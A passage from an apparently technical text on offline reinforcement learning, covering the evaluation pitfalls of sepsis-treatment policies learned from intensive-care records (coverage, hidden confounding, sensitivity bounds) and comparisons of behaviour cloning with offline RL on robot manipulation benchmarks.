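At the obstacle, where half the operators steer left and half steer right, a Gaussian μ̂ assigns high probability to steering straight into it. CQL avoids this error because it doesn't fit a model of the operators' behaviour. Its penalty lowers the value of steering straight ahead whenever the actor proposes it, and no logged action raises that value again. The critic can therefore value both routes above the collision, provided the network can represent such a sharp difference.

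Pessimistic value iteration also accounts for later states, because a large penalty in a poorly covered state lowers the value of every action that leads there. CQL applies its penalty only in logged states, so if the can rolls into a corner that no operator had to reach, the critic's values there depend entirely on how the network generalises.

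## Intensive-care records and what they leave out

Penalties and constraints keep a policy away from actions that people rarely took. They do not help when people acted on information missing from the log, because then even the estimated value of a common action can be wrong. Sepsis treatment is a well-studied example.

Most of these studies use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They usually divide each stay into four-hour steps, and the state summarises measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. An action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. This gives 25 options, including no treatment. The reward usually comes at the end and depends on whether the patient survives.

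### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made this design popular. They clustered the measurements from 17,083 admissions into 750 states and counted how often each treatment led from one state to another. The reward was 100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times and computed the best policy for the resulting model. They built 500 models this way, kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals.

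The AI Clinician had an estimated median value of 84.5 under self-normalised importance sampling, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

A value of 84.5 is hard to believe. Without discounting, a policy under which a share m of patients die is worth 100 − 200m, so 84.5 implies a mortality of about 8 per cent. Discounting shrinks the returns, so the implied mortality is even lower. In the test hospitals, 16.4 per cent of patients died. The policy would therefore have to more than halve deaths from sepsis, which would be extraordinary after over a decade of failed attempts to develop new treatments.

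The comparison also depended on the estimate of the doctors' policy. When Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66 per cent of the time.

### How withholding treatment can score well

For most of the 500 models, a policy of never giving either treatment also had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

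Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill. Doctors never treat the mildly ill, and 95 per cent of them survive. They treat each severely ill patient with probability 0.5 at each of 13 steps, and 60 per cent of these patients survive. Overall survival is 88 per cent. If all the severely ill would die without treatment, a policy of never treating anyone has a true survival rate of 76 per cent.

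This policy agrees with every decision about the mildly ill, so their records all have a weight of 1. A severely ill patient's record counts only if doctors withheld treatment at all 13 steps, a 1 in 8,192 chance. A log with 200 severely ill patients almost certainly contains no such record. Self-normalised importance sampling then averages over the mildly ill alone and estimates a survival rate of 95 per cent. The estimate omits the deaths that the policy would cause, because doctors hardly ever left severely ill patients untreated throughout. In this example the log records severity and μ̂ can be exact, so the only problem is coverage.

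Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep all the records in use by assuming that the AI policy takes its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining 1 per cent over the others. But the recommended action is then about 2,400 times as likely as any other, so a record's weight is still tiny if the clinician disagreed with the policy even once.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured how few patient records contribute to the evaluation of a policy. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under a learned sepsis policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even the evaluation of a policy that always took the doctors' most common action used only 167 records.

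Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively and many die anyway, while the log has almost no evidence about what happens without treatment. The algorithm therefore rated minimal treatment, which doctors rarely tried, above treatments with known poor outcomes. Jeter and colleagues argue that importance sampling rewards this behaviour, because a policy can avoid being judged on difficult cases by acting differently from the doctors.

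In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that a no-treatment policy scores well because the estimator keeps only the healthiest patients. They pointed out that in the test hospitals the AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the doctors.

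This answers the charge that the AI Clinician withholds treatment. The reply also concedes that a policy can score well because the patients whose treatment matched it were healthier, not because the treatment was better. A policy that gives more vasopressors could match an unrepresentative group too. The reply's other evidence is a simulation of the doctors' own policy, which predicted mortality of 22.47 per cent against an actual figure of 22.5. That is a good check of the model for common treatments, but not for the ones on which the AI Clinician and the doctors disagree.

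### Rare doses and coarse time steps

Komorowski and colleagues also defend the AI Clinician by arguing that it recommends only fairly common treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, replicated the system and looked at the remaining cases. In 15 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 1 per cent of the time. In one of these states, most measurements were normal, and doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen 6 times out of 632. One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery. In two of five simulated continuations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor. This is clinically implausible,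 because doctors first wean patients off the drug and monitor them.

The states are also somewhat arbitrary. When Gottesman and colleagues reclustered patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

Jeter and colleagues object to the four-hour steps because vasopressors act almost at once. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The average pressure may then look normal, so the log appears to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient who did not need it. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data.

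They have a stronger answer to a related complaint, that the reward counts only survival and ignores blood pressure. Randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, so rewarding a particular pressure could train the policy to pursue the wrong goal.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. They trained policies with discrete BCQ, using a nearest-neighbour model of the doctors' behaviour, and converted the doses to test each policy on data with a different step size. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and the doctors' policy had a value of 94.1. The table gives the estimated values, their 95 per cent intervals and the effective sample sizes (ESS).

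| Step in training | Value on one-hour data | ESS | Value on four-hour data | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one- and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall. The evidence is weak, since almost all the intervals around the estimated values include the doctors' value, and the policies differ little when tested on four-hour data. Shorter steps also make evaluation harder because each stay contains more decisions. Across all their candidates, estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew, so a high value often relied on data from few patients.

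### When doctors know more than the log

Ji and colleagues also examined a patient who died although every simulated continuation ended in survival. The clinical notes described a large lung tumour, which the model could not represent because its state included only demographics, vital signs, laboratory results, ventilation settings and treatments.

The log can also omit the reason for a decision. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) trained policies that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40 per cent of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not conclude that the doctors were wrong, because families often decide with the doctor to stop treatment, and the data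 did not record those decisions. An algorithm trained on records that show only that these patients went untreated and died could estimate that treatment would have saved them. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such patients by looking for people who died soon after their vasopressors were stopped.

A hidden confounder influences both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the log. It can make a useful drug look harmful. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but half look ill to an experienced doctor, who gives the drug mostly to that half.

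| Appearance | Patients | Given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks well | 500 | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| Looks ill | 500 | 400 | 50% | 40% |

The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups. Giving it to everyone would save 70 per cent of patients, and giving it to nobody would save 60 per cent. The doctors' own practice saves 65 per cent.

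The log does not record patients' appearance. It shows that 290 of the 500 treated patients survived (58 per cent), compared with 360 of the 500 untreated ones (72 per cent). The drug appears to lower survival by 14 percentage points because most of the treated patients were sicker to begin with. More records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

### Why a good μ̂ or a tight limit does not remove the bias

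Among patients with the same chart, doctors give the drug half the time. A model with μ̂ = 0.5 is therefore exactly right given the recorded state, and so perfectly calibrated. Importance sampling with this model estimates the value of "always give the drug" as (290/1,000)/0.5 = 0.58, the same wrong answer.

The correct calculation uses the probability given the patient's appearance, which is 0.8 for patients who look ill and 0.2 for those who look well. It gives (200/0.8 + 90/0.2)/1,000 = 0.70. Nobody can estimate these probabilities from a log that omits appearance.

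A limit on divergence reduces the damage. The table applies the one-step KL solution to the example.

| α | Probability of giving the drug | Estimated survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (copying) | 0.50 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 69.2% | 62.0% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 72.0% | 60.0% |

The penalty determines how far the policy moves from the doctors' behaviour, but the confounded value estimates still determine the direction. Every move away from what the doctors did makes this policy worse while raising its estimated value.

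Copying the doctors is not always safe either, because a cloned policy uses only the chart, which leaves out how ill a patient looks. If the drug raised survival from 40 to 60 per cent in patients who look ill and did nothing for the others, the doctors would save 68 per cent of all patients. A policy that copied them from the chart would give the drug to half of each group and save 65 per cent.

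The same problem appears in simulations, where researchers can run the learned policy and check its value. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag trained a policy on simulated sepsis records that left out glucose levels and diabetes status. Two standard evaluations overestimated the policy's value, and it performed poorly when the researchers ran it.

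### Sensitivity bounds

An analyst who suspects hidden confounding can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Kallus and Zhou developed bounds of this kind for learning and evaluating policies. Let u stand for what the doctor saw. For two possible actions, the bounds assume that knowing u changes the odds of the doctor's choice by at most a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [μ(a|s, u) / (1 − μ(a|s, u))] / [μ(a|s) / (1 − μ(a|s))] ≤ Γ

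Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds of giving the drug are 1 overall, 4 for patients who look ill and 1/4 for those who look well, so the correct Γ is 4. With Γ = 4, each patient's weight, 1/μ(a|s, u), can be anywhere from 1.25 to 5 instead of exactly 2. The lower bound on survival is calculated by giving the smallest weight to every survivor and the largest to every patient who died, and the upper bound by doing the reverse. The results below use self-normalised weights.

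| Γ | Always give the drug | Never give the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 72% |
| 1.2 | 54–62% | 68–76% |
| 4 | 26–85% | 39–91% |

With Γ = 1.2, the analyst would still wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful. The ranges overlap once Γ exceeds about 1.4, and with Γ = 4 they contain the true values of 70 and 60 per cent. But they are then too wide to show whether the drug helps or harms, which would be a reason to keep the doctors' current practice.

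Γ cannot be determined from the log, so someone has to choose it from medical knowledge. Long records make the bounds much wider because the uncertainty multiplies with each decision. With a Γ of 1.2 at each of 13 decisions, a record's weight could be too small by a factor of up to 11.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) limits this growth by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision, as when an unrecorded illness influences whether a doctor starts antibiotics. In a sepsis simulator built to satisfy the assumption, the worst-case bounds allowed reliable choices between policies. In real intensive care, a doctor who notices something about a patient probably uses that information more than once.

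### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable shifts people's decisions but affects the outcome only through those decisions. For the airline records distorted by holiday demand, Shao suggests fuel costs as an instrument, because they change prices without changing how many people want to fly.

For the drug, the instrument could be which doctor is on duty. Suppose one doctor gives it to 60 per cent of patients and another to 40 per cent, and the rota assigns patients to them at random. Survival would be 66 per cent with the first doctor and 64 per cent with the second. Dividing the difference in survival by the difference in treatment rates gives 0.02/0.20 = 0.10, the drug's true effect, even though nobody recorded how ill the patients looked.

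This works only if the rota is unrelated to how sick patients are and the two doctors do not differ in any other way that affects survival. The second condition is doubtful, since a doctor who favours one drug may well make other decisions differently. If the drug's effect varies between patients, the result applies only to those whose treatment depended on who was on duty. This also assumes that the first doctor would give the drug to every patient the second would.

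The estimate is also imprecise, because the two-point difference in survival is only twice its standard error with about 4,500 patients per doctor. Estimating the effect of a policy that makes many decisions per patient requires something that shifts the later decisions too.

### What agreement with clinicians measures

The AI Clinician's developers reported that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for obviously bad policies. When they plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose, they got similar U-shaped curves for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating.

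Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which produces the curve for never treating. The other policies have similar curves because the dose categories are quartiles of a very skewed distribution. All but the top category are close to zero on the plot's scale, so the gap between the recommended dose and the dose received is mostly the dose received.

The same comparison is also falsely reassuring for the confounded drug. Never giving the drug would lower overall survival from 65 to 60 per cent, yet 72 per cent of patients whose treatment matched that policy survived, compared with 58 per cent of those whose treatment did not.

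A learned policy's agreement with doctors' recorded decisions measures how similar it is to existing practice, and so how many records can help to evaluate it. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) therefore expect learning from past records to be most reliable for refining current practice. Agreement cannot show that the doctors were right, or that the policy is right where it differs from them.

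*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds "geometric pessimism" to implicit Q-learning (IQL). Before training, the method measures the average distance from each logged state-action pair to its ten nearest neighbours in the log. It then lowers the reward for isolated pairs, leaving the 30 per cent with the smallest distances unpenalised. This adds little computation, because the penalties never need recalculating, and it raised the score on one Hopper log from 80 to 99. But because the distance depends on the patient's state as well as the treatment, an unusual patient incurs a penalty whatever the doctor does.

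On MIMIC-III, the resulting policy matched doctors' decisions 64 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary IQL. Near the end of the stay, it matched 86 per cent of decisions, compared with 75 per cent for ordinary IQL. Wanjari interprets the higher match near the end as a sign of safety, but the final decisions include those for patients who died. The evidence for better treatment is that the policy's own Q-function gave its actions slightly higher values than the doctors' actions. By the same test, "never give the drug" in the drug example would appear to gain 7 points.

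### Testing advice on doctors

When the AI Clinician appeared, its developers planned to trial it in UK hospitals, according to *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. In their 2019 reply to Jeter and colleagues, they said it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly and called for prospective testing.

Later experiments tested how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the AI Clinician's suggestions influence prescriptions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical-care physicians chose treatments from a grid of options that experts had rated. The study compared how often they chose the best option with how often they would have chosen it by always following the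 advice. It also sorted their choices into options the advice mentioned, neighbouring options, and all others.

These designs can detect whether advice changes decisions, and the expert ratings provide a standard that does not come from the log. The designs cannot measure the advice's effect on survival, which requires a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the advice, so that how ill they look does not affect which group they join.

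## When optimising return beats copying the human

Cloning reproduces both good and bad habits, while offline RL can join the good part of one recording to the good part of another. Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, join the recordings themselves and then clone the result. At each step of a recording, their method looks for a state in another recording that could have come next. It switches to that state if it is at least as likely as the recorded next state under a learned model of the environment and has a higher value under a value function. It then generates an action that leads from the current state to the new one. On simulated robots, cloning the altered recordings always gave a better policy than cloning the originals.

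This helps when recordings contain bad parts to replace. It is less obvious what offline RL could add when every demonstrator is an expert.

### What the theory promises on expert data

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the losses of the two approaches when an episode's total reward is at most 1, as in tasks that reward only success. H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, N the number of logged transitions, |S| the number of states and C* the concentrability for the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the losses are at most

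cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

pessimistic offline RL: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

If the log comes from the best policy and nothing changes at deployment, C* is 1 and the first term of the cloning bound disappears. No algorithm can then improve on cloning in the worst case, because the remaining loss comes from states missing from the log. With a slight mismatch, such as C* = 1.01 with H = 100, the first term is 0.5, half the highest possible return, and more data does not reduce it, whereas the bound for offline RL still shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

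C* exceeds 1 when experts sometimes err. It also exceeds 1 when the task starts from different positions at deployment than in the logged data, even if the experts acted perfectly.

Offline RL can also gain when only a few states are critical, meaning they require a precise action. Many approaches to the drinks can will work, but the arm has to close its fingers in the right place. Offline RL can use rewards to identify all the acceptable approaches, while cloning is trained to match how often people used each one. Kumar and colleagues prove that a constrained form of offline RL does at least as well as cloning in such tasks. However, the proof requires the log to contain every action in every state several times, which human logs do not.

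The last condition is noisy expert data that also covers the area around the best behaviour. With such data, the bound for offline RL grows with √H, compared with H for cloning an equal amount of clean expert data. However, at the level of coverage that gives this result, the bound is itself about √H, which is uninformative when returns cannot exceed 1. With more coverage, the bound is of order (H/N)^(1/4), which is informative for large logs but shrinks slowly as they grow.

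The experiments are more persuasive than this bound. The table shows success rates for cloning and CQL, which lowers the values of actions outside the log. The noisy logs are the same size as the expert logs and come from failed attempts by noisy scripted experts.

| Task | Expert | Cloning, expert log | CQL, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | Script | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
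| Close, open, grasp | Script | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | Script | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hammering a nail | Human | 71.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Opening a door | Human | 86.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Turning a pen | Human | 73.0 | 74.1 | – |
| Moving a ball | Human | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The gains are large on scripted data, but on human data every difference is within the margins of error. The cloning results for the hammer and door tasks are far above the near-zero scores in the ReBRAC comparison, so the set-ups must differ in some important way.

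### Robomimic

The year before, Mandlekar and colleagues had cast doubt on offline RL for human data in the study that introduced the robomimic benchmark. Operators used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms, and most tasks have one log of 200 demonstrations by an experienced operator and another of 300 by six people of mixed skill. In the Lift task an arm raises a cube, in Square it fits a square nut over a rod, and in Transport two arms pass a hammer between them.

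BCQ chooses the highest-valued action from those proposed by a model of the logged behaviour. "Cloning with memory" uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task and log | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-made | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, machine-made | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
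| Can, one operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Square, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Transport, six operators | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

BCQ beat both forms of cloning on the machine-made logs and lost to both on every human log in the table.

In another test, which should have been easy for offline RL, BCQ and CQL did worse than cloning, which doesn't use the reward. One operator performed the Can task twice from each of 100 starting positions, once placing the can correctly and once throwing it out of reach. A hundred good demonstrations are enough for cloning with memory to succeed almost every time, so an algorithm only had to use the reward to ignore the failures. BCQ succeeded 44.7 per cent of the time and CQL 6.0 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for cloning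 and 70.0 per cent for cloning with memory.

All these figures are optimistic for someone who has only a log, because the researchers ran each policy 50 times at regular points during training and reported its best success rate. Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss instead could give a much worse policy, even for cloning. In one test of cloning with memory on the single operator's Square data, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time.

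### Why offline RL failed on these logs

Poor tuning may explain part of CQL's result. Mandlekar and colleagues tuned it mainly on machine-generated Lift data because it did so badly on the harder human tasks. Reducing the learning rate tenfold cut its success rate on the single operator's Lift data from 92.7 to 21.3 per cent. Kumar and colleagues later found that CQL usually did no better than cloning until they tuned it. They tuned it without running policies, for instance by adding regularisation when the Q-values became extremely negative.

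BCQ's poor results are harder to explain away, because the researchers tuned it on the human Square and Transport logs and gave it the same kind of action model as the cloned policy, with the same settings. By their account, the two policies differed only in how they picked an action: the cloned policy sampled one at random from the model, while BCQ chose the one with the highest Q-value. Choosing by Q-value instead of at random lowered success from 95.3 to 32.0 per cent on the single operator's Can data and from 52.7 to 4.0 per cent on the six operators' Square data.

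Dependence on history cannot explain this gap by itself, since neither plain cloning nor BCQ has any memory. Comparing two methods that do have memory, hierarchical cloning (HBC) and IRIS, is more revealing. HBC picks a state to aim for and uses a recurrent policy to reach it. IRIS is identical except that it considers several such states and picks the one with the highest estimated value. On machine-made Lift data, choosing by value raised success from 47.3 to 96.0 per cent. On the six operators' Square data, success fell from 60.7 to 52.7 per cent, and on the hardest single-operator task, hanging a wrench on a frame, it fell from 30.0 to 11.3 per cent. Giving the policy memory therefore did not make the value estimates useful on the human data, although the value function itself still ignored history.

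Half of the paired recordings were failures, so a lack of failures in the log is not the whole explanation either. But these failures were all of one kind and gave an algorithm no information about bad grasps.

Narrow coverage fits the results better as an explanation. BCQ's perturbation network, which slightly adjusts each proposed action, usually helped on machine-generated data. On the single operator's Can data, however, turning it on cut success from 88.7 to 8.0 per cent. Even small departures from a skilled operator's actions apparently lead to regions where little data supports the Q-function's estimates.

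The human and machine-made logs also differ in size. The machine-made Lift log has 225,000 transitions, while the 200 human demonstrations, at about 48 steps each, have fewer than 10,000. The study cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from people's behaviour and how much from having less data.

Sparse rewards make the problem worse. The CQL runs used γ = 0.99, and the single operator's Can demonstrations average 116 steps. Success after that many steps is worth 0.31 at the start. Wasting one step lowers this by only 0.003, so a critic with errors of 0.01 cannot distinguish slightly better actions from slightly worse ones. In Transport, where demonstrations average 469 steps, success is worth only 0.009 at the start. But the machine-made logs had the same kind of reward, so sparse rewards cannot be the only cause.

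### Action chunks

Robot policies now usually predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and carry out several of them before making a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied why this helps cloning. They trained networks to predict 20 actions from one observation, using 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each.

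Operators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. This suggests that people don't respond only to the present, since the current observation would then be at least as informative as an older one. Policies that chose one action at a time from an old observation matched or beat chunked execution on the 90 tasks, so committing to a whole sequence of actions was not necessary.

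In some other settings, a fixed delay did not account for all of chunking's benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to the variety of delays a chunked policy learns, which makes it act like several models combined. A chunked policy run with random delays matched ordinary chunking in simulation and on real robots.

This is also a problem for offline RL, because an ordinary critic evaluates an action in the current state even if the operator chose it in response to an earlier one. Li and colleagues score whole chunks instead. For chunks of h actions, the critic's target is

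rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(h−1)·rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + γ^h·Q(sₜ₊ₕ, next h actions)

A one-step critic with this target would be biased, because the rewards depend on later logged actions that the new policy might not take. The chunked critic avoids this bias by taking those actions as inputs. With h = 5, it also propagates rewards back through a 116-step demonstration in 24 rounds of bootstrapping instead of 116.

Some bias can remain if operators react to chance events within a chunk. Suppose they lift the can when the fingers catch it and reach again when it slips. The log then contains the sequence "close, then lift" only when the catch succeeded, so the critic values that sequence as if the catch were certain. A robot that commits to it will sometimes lift its hand without the can.

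Even so, chunks hardly helped in the offline tests by Li and colleagues, and most of the benefit came with practice.

### A controlled study of cloning

Two papers from October 2026 examine cloning more closely. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) uses scripts to generate demonstrations that imitate human ones. The scripts plan smooth movements through randomly chosen points, vary the grasp and the strategy, and occasionally make a mistake and recover. They can produce up to 200,000 steps per second, so Park and Levine could train on a continuous stream of new data and rule out a shortage of data as a cause of failure.

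On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely even with unlimited data, while those that chose actions in chunks of 25 worked. This was partly because each scripted demonstration followed a plan that could not be inferred from the current state. When the script sampled a new plan at every step, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Giving the policy a history of past states sometimes made it perform worse, even though it predicted the demonstrations more accurately. The policy may have learned to repeat the previous action, or it may have received more unfamiliar inputs. Memory helped a great deal in robomimic, so human demonstrations do depend on history, but adding history does not reliably improve the policy.

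Success also kept improving with network size up to about half a billion parameters. Rescaling the inputs changed success substantially, although the information was the same. In some cases, a larger sample from the same source gave slightly worse policies.

Park and Levine leave offline RL for later work, but they find that cloning can improve a great deal without using rewards, so a weak cloned policy is a poor baseline for judging offline RL. They also find that these effects are less clear on earlier scripted benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that offline RL's wins on such benchmarks carry over to human logs.

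### Offline training on a real robot

In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) compared behaviour cloning with Cal-QL, a version of CQL that stops values from falling too low. They trained both on the same 50 successful human demonstrations of a task in which a real robot arm had to push a peg 50 mm into a board with 1–2 mm of clearance. In 20 trials each, the cloned policy succeeded 70 per cent of the time, while Cal-QL succeeded 10 per cent of the time when it always took its preferred action and 20 per cent when it sampled actions. The sampling version made jerky movements unlike those in the demonstrations and caused four safety violations.

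The gap between 14 successes and at most four is too large to blame on chance, even with only 20 trials. Dodeja and colleagues conclude that offline RL cannot learn a good Q-function from small sets of successful demonstrations. This is plausible, because if every recording ends in success, the learner can use rewards to tell fast actions from slow ones but not to identify which actions fail.

The comparison also favoured cloning in its choice of networks. The cloned policy had memory, a pre-trained image network and a mixture of Gaussians for its actions, while the paper describes its reinforcement-learning agents as having a small image network and a single Gaussian. Some of the gap may therefore come from the networks instead of the training objective.

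### Gains that require new experience

The same paper reports 100 per cent success on the peg task for its own method, Q2RL, but only after the robot practised. Q2RL first runs the cloned policy to estimate the value of each state, V(s). It then assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often, which gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s) + αH(s)

where π is the cloned policy and H(s) is the entropy of its action choices in that state. The formula gives a higher value to actions that people chose more often, so it does not need recorded failures. During practice, the robot takes either the cloned action or a newly learned one, whichever has the higher estimate. After one to two hours of practice, success on a pipe-fitting task rose from 20 to 75 per cent. On a packing task with objects in new places, it rose from 35 to 70 per cent.

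In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, the second October paper, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) study what to do during practice if the original log is no longer available, for example for privacy reasons. They pre-trained three methods that use flow models of the logged behaviour, then let them practise for a million steps on 35 simulated tasks. One version kept training the behaviour model on the agent's new actions, and the other froze it while the critic continued to learn.

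Performance collapsed when cloning continued, because the model forgot the original behaviour and copied the agent's own narrow experience. Varying the weight of the cloning loss from a tenth to ten times its default did not prevent this. In one test with two cubes, final success was 85 per cent when cloning stopped immediately and 40 per cent when it never stopped. Freezing the model also prevented the collapse on the six operators' Can and Lift data from robomimic. It did not work when a single Gaussian replaced the flow model, probably because a Gaussian cannot represent several distinct actions for the critic to choose between.

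These gains, like most of those of π*0.6, came after robots had tried their own actions. Islam and colleagues show that human demonstrations can still help reinforcement learning by providing a record of sensible actions, while the critic learns from new experience which of those actions are best.

### Which data favour which approach

Copying is better when the log is a small set of skilled, successful demonstrations and the task will start from the same positions as they did. It also suits tasks where nearly every step has to be right, because few states have several acceptable actions for a method to identify from rewards. The evidence for copying is strongest in precise robot manipulation, provided that the policy has memory or predicts several actions at a time.

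Mixed skill alone is not a reason to prefer offline RL. Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations by their two least skilled operators to 100 by the two best on the Square task. Success with BCQ, an offline RL method, fell from 32.0 to 15.3 per cent, although such methods are supposed to cope with bad data. Plain cloning fell from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent, while cloning with memory rose from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent.

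Offline RL is more likely to beat cloning when the log is large, includes both good and bad outcomes of similar choices, and covers the area around good behaviour. Varied starting positions also help. Kumar and colleagues tested CQL and cloning on a simulated four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze. With ordinary expert data, the two did about equally well, with CQL at 55.9 per cent and cloning at 53.2. With more varied starting positions, CQL reached 67.0 per cent and cloning 55.2.

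Offline RL has an advantage over cloning on long tasks when no single recording is good throughout but an algorithm can join the best parts of several. It improved modestly on cloning with the StarCraft log, which contains millions of wins and losses from human games.

When it is safe to run a cloned policy, Kumar and colleagues suggest recording its attempts and adding them to the data for offline RL. This provides examples of mistakes and recoveries, which are rare in skilled operators' logs, but it means learning from more than the original log.
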